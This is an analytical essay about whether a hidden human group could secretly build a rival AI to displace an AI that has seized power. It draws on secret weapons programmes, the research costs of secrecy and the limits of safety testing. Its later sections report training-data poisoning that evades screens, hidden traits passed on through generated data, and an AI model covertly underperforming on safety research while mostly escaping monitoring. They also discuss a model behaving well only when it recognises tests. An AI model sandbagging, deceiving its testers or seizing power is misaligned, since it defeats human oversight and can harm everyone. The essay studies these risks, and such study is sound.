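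The incumbent could also discover a hidden project through its members' families. At Los Alamos, the government housed scientists' families on the site and sent their children to school behind fences. A small hidden group could hardly take so many people with it, and anyone left behind could notice an absence and mention it to a friend. The experts' absence would be even easier to notice. Perhaps several thousand people know how to train a large model, few enough for the incumbent to check every day that each one is where they should be. AI workers would therefore help most by replacing these experts. The electricians and drivers whom AI can't replace are much harder to pick out because there are millions of them.

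### Whether people would serve the incumbent

People may be less willing to inform for a hostile AI than for a rival state. The best Soviet sources believed in a cause or, like Theodore Hall, feared what one country might do with a monopoly on the bomb. An AI that had seized power would have a greater monopoly than the United States ever did, so someone with Hall's convictions would be more likely to join the group than to betray it. The Manhattan Project's official history attributes the project's secrecy mainly to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers rather than to fear of punishment, and people who saw themselves as defending humanity might feel an even stronger bond.

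However, many informers don't share the aims of the power they serve. The East German secret police had around 180,000 informers in 1989, about 1 percent of the population, and recruited some of them with favours or pressure. Greenglass, who had spied out of conviction, later testified against his sister in a bargain that spared his wife from prosecution. Threats to a member's children could work the same way.

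Some people might also inform on principle. The CIA journal article notes that many people who work on AI feel conflicted about it, and it recommends appealing to their fear of the technology when recruiting them. A member who came to believe the counter-AI was turning out misaligned too might see reporting it as the lesser evil. Others might inform unknowingly, because the incumbent could pose as a government, an employer or another resistance group.

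Loyalty would therefore probably reduce the number of people who volunteer to inform much more than the number whom the incumbent could frighten or deceive into informing. If each member had a 1 percent chance of betraying the project each year, ten people running a saved model would have about an 82 percent chance of avoiding betrayal for two years. A project with 200 people would have about a 2 percent chance, even if the incumbent never found the building.

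## How long past secret weapons programmes stayed hidden

Several governments have built nuclear or biological weapons in secret while foreign intelligence agencies looked for them. They had to hide large sites, unusual equipment and many people for years, as the builders of a rival AI would.

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms inside a reactor, or enriched uranium, which has an unusually high share of uranium's rarer form, uranium-235. Producing one of these materials is the largest and most visible part of a bomb programme, so most of the nuclear cases here concern reactors and enrichment plants.

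### Suspecting, locating, understanding and stopping

Years can pass between outsiders suspecting a programme, locating a site, understanding what the site is for, and stopping the work. The dates below come from declassified documents and public statements, so some agencies may have known earlier.

| Programme | Work began | Suspected | Site located | Purpose understood | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
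| Israel's Dimona reactor | 1958 | 1958 | 1960 | December 1960 | Never |
| Biopreparat (Soviet biological weapons) | Early 1970s | By 1979 | Mostly 1989 | 1989 | 1992, on Russia's own orders |
| South Africa's bombs | About 1974 | By 1977 | 1977, test site only | 1978 | 1989, by its own government |
| Iraq's enrichment | 1982 | Before it began | 1991 | June 1991 | 1991 |
| Libya's purchases | 1997 | About 2000 | By 2003 | By 2002 | December 2003 |
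| Iran's Natanz plant | About 2000 | Before it began | 2002 | 2002 | First bombed in June 2025 |
| Iran's Fordow plant | 2006 or 2007 | Before it began | By 2009 | By 2009 | First bombed in June 2025 |
| Syria's al-Kibar reactor | 2001 | By 2003 | About 2005 | Spring 2007 | September 2007 |
| North Korea's Yongbyon enrichment plant | 2009 | Before it began | 2010 | November 2010 | Never |

| Programme | Size | What gave it away | Progress by the time outsiders understood it |
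|---|---|---|---|
| Dimona | One reactor and a plutonium plant | A businessman's remark, then photographs | Still under construction |
| Biopreparat | About 45 sites and at least 25,000 staff | A defector | Weapons in stock, new ones in testing |
| South Africa | Six bombs; about 300 staff at the bomb plant by 1989 | Satellite images of the test site | No complete bomb yet |
| Iraq | 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers | A defector, then inspectors | 18 to 30 months from enough uranium for a bomb |
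| Libya | Orders for 10,000 centrifuges | Its suppliers | A few test machines |
| Natanz | Room for about 50,000 centrifuges | An Iranian exile group | About 160 centrifuges assembled |
| Fordow | Room for about 3,000 centrifuges | Foreign intelligence agencies | No centrifuges installed |
| Al-Kibar | One reactor, producing about 25 megawatts of heat | Satellite images and photographs from inside | Nearly finished |
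| Yongbyon | 2,000 centrifuges | North Korea showed it to American visitors | Running, according to North Korea |

Outsiders took between one and a half years (Yongbyon) and about sixteen (Biopreparat) to understand these programmes, with a median of about four. For seven of the nine, they took longer than a two-year training run would. But the median was only two and a half years for the five programmes that began after 1990, compared with six and a half for the four older ones. Allison and Herzog (2025) explain in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that detection improved in bursts, usually after a crisis. The discovery of Iraq's programme, for example, led to broader inspection powers. However, nine cases are too few to establish a trend, and Iran and North Korea were already under close watch when they built their plants.

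### Watchers who expected something else

Iraq's main method of enriching uranium went unnoticed partly because foreign experts thought no country would choose it. Davis and Kay (1992), who served on the UN inspection teams, describe their findings in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*. Iraq had built calutrons, machines that use a magnet to bend a beam of electrically charged uranium atoms. The lighter atoms curve more sharply, so the machine can collect them separately. The Manhattan Project had used calutrons, but they were inefficient and needed enormous amounts of electricity. Iraq had plenty of cheap hydroelectric power, and it started from unclassified American data.

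The calutron plant at Tarmiya had a 175-megawatt substation, nearly three times the power of the largest AI project considered here. Foreign analysts saw the plant but thought it might make missiles or house centrifuges, the spinning cylinders most countries use for enrichment. Early in the 1991 Gulf War, an American aircraft diverted from another mission hit the main building with a few rockets. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people removing equipment, which convinced the Americans that the building was important. Bombers destroyed Tarmiya and an identical site in northern Iraq before anyone outside the country knew what either was for.

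A physicist who had worked at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, says in an account on the Nuclear Weapon Archive that in 1979 he came across evidence that Iraq was interested in calutrons. If he is right, one expert suspected Iraq of pursuing this method twelve years before inspectors confirmed it.

American officials also misread or mislaid several clues to Israel's Dimona reactor. Cohen and Burr (2015), in *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project*, trace these mistakes through declassified documents. In April 1958 the head of Israel's atomic energy commission told an American diplomat that Israel planned an "experimental" reactor. US intelligence assumed he meant a small research reactor an American company was supplying. In June 1959 Norwegian officials told an American official that Norway was selling Israel heavy water, which lets a reactor run on ordinary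 uranium. The record of that conversation was misplaced, and senior officials didn't see it until December 1960.

By then the Americans had heard about Dimona from another source. In July 1960 an employee of the company supplying the research reactor told them what an Israeli oil executive had said to him about a French project in the desert. That September the American ambassador flew near the site by helicopter, and someone on board asked what it was. Addy Cohen, an Israeli treasury official, made up on the spot that it was a textile plant. Photographs from later that year clearly show the Dimona reactor's dome.

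An incumbent AI would be much less likely to lose a memo or fail to connect two reports. It could still look for the wrong things, for example by searching only for large training runs. But the Iraqi case shows that such a mistake gives the builders little protection if the watcher is willing to attack what it doesn't understand.

### Civilian purposes and control of territory

These governments all controlled the land around their sites, and most had a harmless explanation for what they were building. Israel's small, open and legal American reactor helped disguise the large French one. Iraq developed its first calutrons at Tuwaitha, a research centre that inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited regularly. The inspectors checked only the nuclear material Iraq had declared, so they had no reason to enter the other buildings. Tarmiya had neither visible defences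 nor multiple outer fences, but the whole area around it was closed to civilians.

Biopreparat hid inside a real civilian industry. The Soviet Union had joined the treaty banning biological weapons, so it classified its work on them even more highly than its nuclear weapons (Zilinskas, 2016, *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*). According to a University of Maryland (2013) presentation, people were given one of three explanations, depending on their access. Institutes told local people that they did civilian research, which was true of about 15 percent of their work. Staff with more access were told that the rest was defence against biological attack. Only people with a special clearance were officially told that it was for weapons. At Vector, a virus research institute, 30 of the 4,200 staff had that clearance.

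This is probably the most successful example of compartmentalisation on record, although it may have deceived outsiders more than staff. Igor Domaradsky, a senior scientist in the programme, thought that even the youngest employees must have understood what the work was for. The secret police also had two departments in every institute to control documents and communications. A hidden AI group could copy the clearances but would have no police force to enforce them.

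In MIT News' *How countries go nuclear and why some do not*, the political scientist Vipin Narang says that American intelligence had a poor view of South Africa's nuclear weapons programme because the country was in the Southern Hemisphere. The AI in power might have similar blind spots at first, but satellites now photograph the whole planet.

### Suppliers, defectors, images and samples

Libya tried to buy a complete nuclear bomb programme from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan. American and British agencies infiltrated the network, and in October 2003 they intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Two months later the Libyan government gave up the programme. Khan had also supplied Iran and North Korea, so investigating one supplier exposed several customers. A secret AI project that bought chips from a smuggler could be exposed in the same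 way.

Iraq did better with its suppliers. Davis and Kay report that it bought large iron parts for its calutrons from European foundries in a rough form that looked harmless, then finished them in Iraq. It also obtained restricted centrifuge equipment from many Western companies. American intelligence discovered some of this trade, but the much larger calutron programme continued. In April 1991 an official told Congress that a 1989 assessment had described Iraqi attempts to buy centrifuge parts as "uncovered and stopped", according to the Wilson Center's *Proliferation Watch* (2013).

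Defectors revealed what other sources had missed in the two largest programmes. While the first UN inspection team was in Iraq in May 1991, an engineer fled the country and described the calutron project. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989. The Federation of American Scientists reports that he revealed a biological weapons effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. The number of employees is still uncertain, with estimates of 25,000 (The Spectator, 1993) and more than 40,000.

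Satellite images were most useful when analysts already had some idea of what they were seeing. In August 1977 the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev told President Jimmy Carter that Soviet satellites had spotted preparations for a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. American satellites photographed the site within days, and South Africa called off the test under international pressure, but it went on to build six bombs. Syria's reactor was harder to recognise from above because it was in a plain, square building and was cooled by river water through buried pipes instead of by cooling towers. American analysts had images of the building by about 2005 but didn't know it was a reactor until they saw photographs from inside in 2007.

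Environmental samples mostly confirmed suspicions about places inspectors could already visit. In 2003 Iran renovated a Tehran workshop where it had tested centrifuges, but IAEA inspectors still found particles of highly enriched uranium there. They also found man-made uranium at al-Kibar after Syria had cleared away the ruins. North Korea gave American officials metal samples and reactor records to show it was cooperating, and laboratories found traces of enriched uranium on both.

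### Programmes that outsiders knew about but did not stop

Dimona, Biopreparat and South Africa's bomb programme all continued after being discovered, and their survival makes hiding look safer than it was. When US intelligence understood the Dimona project, President Dwight Eisenhower had only weeks left in office and did not want a confrontation with Israel. Later presidents pressed for inspections, until Richard Nixon accepted Israel's nuclear status on condition that it stayed secret. American assessments also became less certain after the discovery. *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons* (Burr and Cohen, 2024) describes a December 1960 report that correctly stated Dimona would have a plant to separate plutonium. Until the late 1960s, every later assessment that Burr and Cohen know of left open whether it would have one.

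The Western response to the Soviet programme was also slow. An anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in April 1979 strengthened existing suspicions. According to the Office of the Historian's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, an American committee concluded in March 1980 that a military laboratory there very probably still had an active biological weapons programme. The State Department did not agree that the evidence proved current production. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) reports that, after Pasechnik's defection, the United States and Britain protested privately in May 1990, and the Soviet foreign minister replied in August that his country had no biological weapons. Western governments did not want to weaken the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, by making the matter public. President Boris Yeltsin officially ended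 the programme in April 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, though Zilinskas believes that parts of it continued.

American analysts saw few ways to put pressure on South Africa. Governments feared that attacking North Korea's nuclear sites would start a war that could devastate Seoul. Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz operated for years despite sanctions and the Stuxnet worm.

Israel's bombing of the Syrian reactor at al-Kibar is the closest parallel to what an incumbent AI might do. Israel obtained photographs from inside the reactor in early 2007 and asked the United States to bomb it. President George W. Bush declined because his intelligence agencies could not confirm that Syria had a weapons programme. Israel bombed the reactor that September, about six months after seeing the photographs. Narang says Syria was within weeks of finishing it. An incumbent AI would probably require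 less proof than Bush did and act faster than Israel did, and it might not fear retaliation.

Past secret programmes look much less successful if we assume that each would have ended as soon as outsiders understood it. Israel would have lost its reactor before finishing it, and South Africa would have had to stop before completing a bomb. Only Biopreparat and the North Korean plant had reached their immediate goals before outsiders understood them. Both belonged to states that already had nuclear weapons, which would have given even a determined adversary reason to hesitate.

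The group would also come under suspicion earlier. American officials had to decide which countries were worth investigating, while an incumbent AI would already have its watchlist of AI researchers. The group's safety would then depend mainly on how long it could hide its site.

### Programmes missing from the record

Narang counts 29 countries that made some effort towards nuclear weapons, of which 19 tried to build a bomb and 10 succeeded. Among the countries that tried to hide the whole effort without a powerful protector, only South Africa succeeded. These figures may make secrecy look harder than it is because, like Grimes's sample of conspiracies, they leave out the secrets that nobody discovered. A country that quietly started a small programme and gave it up, for example, might not appear in any of them.

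Some small projects did stay hidden for a long time. Knox and Squassoni (2021) mention unreported nuclear activities in South Korea and Egypt. In 2004 South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had separated a little plutonium in 1982 and enriched a fraction of a gram of uranium in 2000. These were laboratory experiments, closer in scale to a few people running a saved model than to an organisation with thousands of staff.

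A complete secret arsenal is less likely to be missing from the record. A nuclear bomb deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it, so most governments eventually test one or at least let others suspect it. South Africa was an exception, dismantling its bombs before President F. W. de Klerk revealed them in March 1993. Without his announcement, historians might still disagree about whether it had finished any. A group with a counter-AI might have no reason to reveal it until it was ready to act, so a successful project could leave even less evidence.

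The known cases seem to have come to light partly by chance, since Pasechnik and the Iraqi engineer could have chosen not to defect. Zilinskas notes that all documents from the time on the Soviet biological programme remain classified, so without the scientists' accounts outsiders would know little about its size.

Programmes may also seem to have stayed hidden for longer than they did, because intelligence agencies often keep quiet about what they know. When the American, British and French leaders revealed Iran's enrichment site at Fordow in September 2009, American officials said they had already been watching it for several years.

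Even when a programme stays secret, the watchers may know a great deal about it. RAND's *Deception in Covert Nuclear Weapons Development* (2016) examines programmes in South Africa, Iraq and India. In each case, American officials knew that the country wanted nuclear weapons and might be able to build them, but they didn't know how much progress it had made. They learned of India's May 1998 test from CNN. An AI already in power might tolerate this much uncertainty if it only wanted a warning, but probably not if it was determined to prevent a rival.

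### How the traces of an AI project differ

An AI project leaves no radioactive material. Inspectors can wipe a cloth over a wall and detect uranium from work that ended years earlier, but no similar test exists for a training run. Once the group has removed the chips and disks, an inspector might find heavy cables, cooling equipment and electricity bills, all of which could have belonged to another business. The group therefore has a better chance than Iran or Syria of hiding what it did at a site it has left, though this doesn't help it while the chips are still running.

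Electricity use can make an AI project easier or harder to hide than a centrifuge plant, depending on the project's size. A centrifuge plant that makes enough uranium for one bomb a year can run on roughly 100 kilowatts. Sixteen AI chips use a quarter of that, a 400-chip site uses about six times the plant's power, and a 4,000-chip site uses 64 times the plant's power. Centrifuges also need uranium and specialised materials, and the uranium then has to be built into a bomb. AI chips need only power, cooling and data, but they come from far fewer manufacturers than the parts Iraq bought.

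*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) compares AI with missiles and biological weapons, which pose very different problems for inspectors. A missile silo is large, stays in one place and has no civilian use. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, so inspectors have to look closely at legitimate businesses. A big AI cluster is as visible as other heavy industry but, like a fermenter, can do permitted or forbidden work. This ambiguity helps the group only while the incumbent lets people use AI chips.

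Software is also far easier to copy than bomb material. After Israel destroyed the reactor at al-Kibar, Syria would have had to build another to replace it. A model with a trillion weights fits on a single large hard drive, so the group could keep a copy elsewhere in case it lost a site. Daley argues that for treaty inspectors, finding a forbidden training run after someone has copied the model "provides information, not a warning". An incumbent AI would have the same problem, although it could still search for the chips needed to run the copy.

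Allison and Herzog explain that inspectors concentrate on the production of bomb material because the final assembly of a weapon can be done in a small laboratory and is hard to observe. A group that used a saved model to skip pretraining would resemble a country that already had its plutonium. However, the saved model may be too weak to matter against the incumbent, while a bomb made from ordinary plutonium is still powerful.

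### Hiding without a state

Most of the successful deceptions relied on powers that only a government has. On 23 June 1991, Iraqi officials stopped UN inspectors from entering a military site. The inspectors got in three days later and found it empty. On 28 June they arrived unannounced at another site. While guards blocked the gate, about 100 trucks left through the back, and Iraqi security men fired on the inspectors who photographed them. Iraq could risk being caught hiding something because the inspectors had no armed escort and had to appeal to the UN Security Council. A private group that refused entry to an incumbent AI would only confirm the incumbent's suspicions.

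The Japanese religious sect Aum Shinrikyo more closely resembles a group without a state. It bought chemicals through its own companies and in 1993 began building a factory near Mount Fuji to make sarin, a nerve gas. Neighbours complained of strange smells in July 1994, and in November police scientists found a chemical in soil near the site that sarin leaves when it breaks down. The programme had stayed hidden for about a year and a half, in a democracy whose police were wary of investigating a religious organisation. Four months later, the police were still preparing a raid when members released sarin on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995. An AI already in power would have had no reason to wait that long after finding the same evidence.

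## What secrecy costs in research speed and safety

Secrecy protects a project but slows it down, so the project has to stay hidden for longer. Researchers who can't talk freely repeat one another's work and miss mistakes that an outsider would notice. A recruit who takes three months to vet misses an eighth of a two-year project. The group would also have no online tools, no help from the people who maintain its software and no independent reviewers.

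A precaution is worth taking only if it lowers the monthly risk of detection enough to more than offset the time it adds. If stricter rules added six months to a two-year project, a detection rate of 5 percent a month would have to fall to about 4 percent to keep the chance of staying hidden the same. Most of the delay would be in preparation, post-training and testing, since the length of the main training run depends on the chips.

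### Groves and the Los Alamos colloquium

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project on the principle that people should know only what their own job required. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* reports that small teams could not inspect or discuss one another's work, and that officials divided up the blueprints of the production plants so that nobody could infer much from one part. It also says officials told plant managers to spread orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Groves thought the policy also made people more efficient by making them "stick to their knitting". Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, adds that Groves saw the scientists' work as only one of many critical components.

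In June 1943 Groves, Robert Oppenheimer of Los Alamos and Arthur Compton of the Chicago laboratory agreed on what the two laboratories could tell each other. They named the people who could exchange information and barred them from sharing anything about production reactors, weapons or schedules. The laboratories could discuss the most sensitive matters only when Oppenheimer or a designated group leader visited Chicago.

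Inside Los Alamos, Oppenheimer was much more open. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, he gave written material to anyone who could work more effectively with it, and the laboratory held a weekly colloquium on its technical problems. Groves complained that people there discussed too much of the overall project. Oppenheimer replied that the colloquium was good for morale, and they compromised by admitting scientists but not technicians. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of engineering details from Chicago and Oak Ridge, even though Los Alamos needed them.

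Many scientists thought the wider policy did serious damage. The physicist Leo Szilard told Congress that the project could have had the bomb eighteen months earlier if compartments had not kept people from putting "two and two together". Eighteen months is about half the time between the Army's takeover in 1942 and the first bombs. But Szilard was one of the policy's fiercest critics, and nobody can test his estimate. Edward Condon decided after a month at Los Alamos that he would be more useful elsewhere. James Franck's judgement is perhaps more persuasive, because he accepted that the Army had to be strict but still thought the policy had wasted talent and "precious time".

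Richard Feynman gave a more concrete example in a 1975 talk, *Los Alamos from Below*. Young soldiers were running long calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers meant, and had finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them about the bomb, they finished nine in three months. They also reorganised their work, so knowing its purpose probably doesn't explain the whole improvement. Feynman was also recalling events from thirty years before.

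In his other example, workers at Oak Ridge were storing uranium without knowing that too much of it in one place could start a chain reaction. A visiting physicist from Los Alamos noticed the danger, and Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain it. Someone who prepares training data without knowing what the model is for could make a similarly dangerous mistake.

Secrecy can also keep a project from learning about useful work in another organisation. President Roosevelt had kept the Navy out of the bomb project, and Groves was not up to date on the Navy's research. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts how Oppenheimer wrote to Groves in April 1944 about a Navy physicist, Philip Abelson, who was building a plant to enrich uranium. Groves quickly ordered a version with 2,142 columns, compared with Abelson's 100. Secrecy only partly explains the delay in adopting Abelson's method, because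 the project's leaders had reviewed it in 1942 and 1943 and given it low priority.

The hidden group would probably do best to copy Los Alamos, with free discussion among researchers and strict limits for everyone else. Thirty researchers can form 435 pairs. If the group divided them into five closed teams of six, only 75 pairs, or 17 percent, could still talk. If solving a problem took two people's knowledge, and the teams were chosen at random, those two people would be in different teams about five times out of six. Choosing the teams sensibly would improve those odds, but researchers can't always predict which ideas will fit together.

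Dividing the researchers would also do little to protect the group, because any one of them could reveal the site's location, which is all the incumbent would need. Limiting what builders and suppliers know would slow research much less. If the researchers share their work freely, a traitor among them learns everything, as Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall did at Los Alamos. Both were scientists, so the compromise over the colloquium would not have kept either out.

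### Secret patents in the Second World War

Most evidence on how secrecy harms research comes from participants' opinions. *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) studies something closer to an experiment. During World War II, the US patent office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, about one in 25 of those filed, on subjects such as radar, cryptography and synthetic materials. Inventors could not appeal the orders and risked prison if they disclosed the applications. The government lifted nearly all the orders together in November 1945.

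Gross used citations in later patents to measure how much other inventors built on each invention. Officials chose important inventions to keep secret, and the secret patents ended up with over one and a half times as many citations as ordinary ones, so comparing the two groups directly would be misleading. Because the secrecy orders ended together, an invention from 1940 could stay secret for years, while one from 1945 stayed secret for only a few months. Gross compared each secret patent with others of the same type and year, then examined how the difference changed between 1940 and 1945.

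Among companies outside the government's war research, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15 percent more likely to be cited than those filed in 1940. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left public showed no such pattern. Neither did companies' citations of their own earlier patents, which makes sense because a company under a secrecy order still knew about its own work. Most of the missing follow-up inventions would have come three or four years later. After that the gap faded, so secrecy seems to have delayed progress rather than prevented it permanently.

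Companies that received many secrecy orders moved their patenting into other fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. It was strongest among small companies and those without government research contracts. The policy did keep secrets, however, since new technical words from the secret patents became much more common in books and other patents only from 1945.

Gross found no detectable loss of follow-up work for war research contractors. This may be because they could ask permission to share secret inventions with trusted partners, but having the government as a customer may also have helped. The finding gives some support to the Los Alamos approach of sharing freely within a closed circle. But the contractors' circle included companies and universities across the country, while the group would have a few dozen people at most. The study also excludes patents from the Manhattan Project,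 so it can't be used to settle the argument between Szilard and Groves.

### Five levels of protection

A modern AI company faces the same choice over its algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make its models better or cheaper. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study based partly on the judgements of 20 experts, sets out five levels of protection. Insights are harder to protect than model weights because some are short enough to leak in a casual conversation. The main defence is therefore compartmentalisation, which becomes stricter from the second level up.

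| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures | Price to the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Basic monitoring of computers and networks | Very little |
| 2 | A professional with a few weeks and $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it | Low |
| 3 | Ten professionals with months and $1 million, or a disloyal employee | Formal compartments, no personal devices, monitoring of staff behaviour | Noticeable limits on how people work |
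| 4 | A hundred specialists with a year and $10 million | Two-person access, travel limits, no outside AI coding assistants | Major changes to daily work and private life |
| 5 | A thousand specialists with years and $1 billion | One compartment per person for the most sensitive work, no remote work, perhaps living on site | Severe limits, and facilities that take years to build |

The study follows one request through every level. A researcher choosing training data wants to know how a colleague's training recipe depends on the data. At level 1, she opens the recipe and reads it. At level 2, her manager asks the other team, which sends a summary. At level 3, the summary travels through a channel that records it and raises an alert. At level 4, two people must approve the transfer. At level 5, the researcher doesn't know who works on the recipe. She sends her request through an administrator,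 two people write a reply, a security officer checks it, and someone delivers it by hand.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not measure how long any of this takes. The experts agreed that the strictest measures were burdensome, and disagreed mainly about whether they were worth it. Restricting access to prevent theft also makes research less accurate, because a researcher who sees only a summary can't check the original for mistakes.

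The group would face an attacker stronger than any in the table, but it may not be able to reach even level 5. According to the study, companies will probably need government help to reach the two highest levels. A small group living at an isolated site would already meet some of the level 5 rules, such as the ban on remote work. Other rules make little sense for a group of 10 to 30 researchers, each of whom would have to cover several specialities. All five levels protect what an organisation knows, but the group would also have to hide that it exists.

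### Too few people to judge the AI

Secrecy may do more harm to safety than to speed. Kokotajlo (2025), a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* that a company close to human-level AI would be tempted to hide its progress. Only a few insiders, under pressure to move quickly, would then know enough to judge whether the system was aligned, and most of the world's experts on alignment could not examine the evidence. Secrecy would also let a few people gain enormous power without anyone else having a say. Kokotajlo therefore wanted companies to be much more open.

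Kokotajlo's remedy of publishing safety evidence would not work for a hidden group. A company that publishes may lose its lead, but a hidden group would reveal itself and lose the whole project, so it has to work in secret or not at all. The reasons for worrying about secrecy still apply, and the group would probably have even fewer people qualified to judge its safety evidence than a company has.

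A simple model shows why adding more insiders wouldn't solve this. Suppose there is a chance c that a flaw lies in a blind spot that all the reviewers share. Otherwise each of n reviewers independently misses it with probability m. The chance that everyone misses it is

c + (1 − c) × mⁿ.

In an invented example, reviewers have a 20 percent chance of sharing a blind spot that hides a flaw. Otherwise, each has an independent 50 percent chance of missing it. Five reviewers all miss the flaw 22.5 percent of the time, and fifty still miss it 20 percent of the time. Five reviewers from different backgrounds, with only a 5 percent chance of a shared blind spot, miss it 8 percent of the time. Independent outsiders are valuable because they are less likely to share a group's blind spots, but a hidden group can't consult them.

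The group would have some advantages over a company. It would have no investors or product launches to worry about, and its members would know from experience what a misaligned AI can do. It could save alignment research published before the takeover. But its members would have risked their lives to build the counter-AI, which would make it hard for them to conclude that it was too dangerous to use.

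### Flaws inherited from the incumbent

The group could also unknowingly copy a flaw, because almost everything it started from would come from the world that produced the incumbent.

| Starting material | How a flaw could get in | Cost of avoiding it |
|---|---|---|
| A saved model | Its makers used the same methods or data as the incumbent's makers | Using a weaker model, or training from nothing |
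| Recent text from the web | The incumbent or a related model wrote some of it | Much less efficient training on older text |
| Examples written by a saved model | The examples pass on the model's own traits | Writing them by hand, which takes more people |
| AI assistants | They do poor work or sabotage it | More human staff, and so more possible informers |

Checking training data may not reveal that the incumbent has tampered with it. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested whether training data could pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. They told Claude to write such data for a small research model and let it practise against the screen, and it succeeded after enough attempts. An incumbent could have planted similar data in public text collections before anyone knew it was hostile. This would be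 harder if the group kept its screening method secret, because the incumbent could not practise against it. The experiment also doesn't show how well the approach would work on a large model.

Screening may sometimes fail because the data contains nothing visible to remove. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models, so the risk may be lower if the group's saved model is unrelated to the incumbent. But the group might not know where the incumbent came from.

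Text from before AI-written pages became common would be safer. But if the twelvefold gain that Patel and Han measured from better data holds for large models, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP on text from 2019 would do only about as well as a run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP on text from 2025. The group would lose most of the benefit of its computing power to get cleaner data, and it would still have to worry about tampered chips.

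AI assistants could damage the project even if they weren't trying to help the incumbent. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (OpenAI, 2026) reported that the company's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the work was presented as safety research and about 16 percent when it was presented as capabilities research. The difference was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed the problem, and the company did not find the exact cause.

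An older OpenAI model showed essentially no such gap, so not all AI assistants have this fault, and a hidden group would use different models. But the finding is worrying for a group with few safety researchers, whose safety work would probably lag behind anyway. The group would have to run many matched comparisons, as OpenAI did, to notice such a gap.

### What a hidden team could test

Complete access to its own model would give the group one big advantage in testing. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. The three teams that could study the weights and training data all discovered the aim. The fourth could only send the model questions, and failed. A few skilled people can therefore find a hidden flaw quickly. But those teams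 knew there was something to find, and the model was not clever enough to outwit them.

At a minimum, the group could test the model's behaviour in a wide range of situations, including some in which it appeared to be unobserved, and examine its internal activity for signs of deception. The group could also plant known flaws in copies of the model and see how many its testers found. If they missed half, the group would know not to trust a test that found no flaws in the real model.

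Reading test results would limit the group more than computing power. Sixteen H100s could run a million test conversations of 10,000 tokens each in about eight days with a model like Qwen3-235B, even at a tenth of their efficiency in training. At half an hour per conversation, ten people working full-time would need 25 years to read them all. The group would have to let AI models read most of them, and those models might have the same flaw as the model being tested.

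Even a counter-AI that passes every test could misbehave in use. If a model misbehaves with probability p in each independent test, it passes n tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 percent when p is roughly 3/n. A model that passes a thousand tests could still misbehave about three times in a thousand, which would mean thousands of failures if the counter-AI made millions of decisions. The calculation holds only if the tests resemble real use. A misaligned model that recognised the tests could behave well in all of them, and the group can't safely test how the counter-AI would act if it had a real chance to take power.

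### The pressure to use it early

Every month of testing is another month in which the incumbent might find the project. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the finished model is misaligned, and that each month of testing has a one-in-three chance of exposing a flaw that is still hidden. The group scraps the model if it finds one. Count the use of a trustworthy AI as +1, the use of a misaligned AI as −1, and discovery or scrapping as 0. After t months of testing, the expected result is

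(1 − r)ᵗ × (0.7 − 0.3 × (2/3)ᵗ),

where r is the monthly detection rate. At 5 percent a month, the group does best to test for three months. At 10 percent, it should test for two. At 25 percent, it should use the model immediately, with the full 30 percent chance that it is misaligned. A single visit from an inspector could raise the group's estimate of r that much, so the decision might come down to one frightening afternoon.

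Groves made a similar trade in 1943 when he ordered Oppenheimer's clearance, even though security officers had doubts about Oppenheimer because of his past links with communists. Groves later wrote that finishing the bomb mattered most in such decisions and that "speed of accomplishment was paramount". The people running a hidden AI project could easily use the same reasoning to go ahead before finishing a safety test.

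### A second misaligned AI or the first one

Whether that would be reckless depends on how bad life under the incumbent is. Let G be the gain if a trustworthy counter-AI replaces the incumbent, and D the extra harm if a misaligned one does. If the chance of misalignment is m, using the counter-AI is better than leaving the incumbent in place when (1 − m) × G is greater than m × D, or

m < G / (G + D).

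If the incumbent is about to kill everyone, a second misaligned AI could hardly be worse. The added harm from a misaligned replacement (D) is then close to zero, so almost any chance of success justifies the attempt. If D equals the gain from an aligned replacement (G), the group should accept a risk of misalignment of up to 50 percent. If the incumbent mostly leaves people alone and its replacement might exterminate them, D could be nine times G, and the limit would fall to 10 percent.

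Whether building a rival AI is worth the risk depends on why the AI in power spared people. They have little to lose if it is keeping them only until robots can replace them, but if it spared them out of slight benevolence, they could lose a great deal and might reasonably decide not to build a rival at all. The group considering it may not know which situation it is in.

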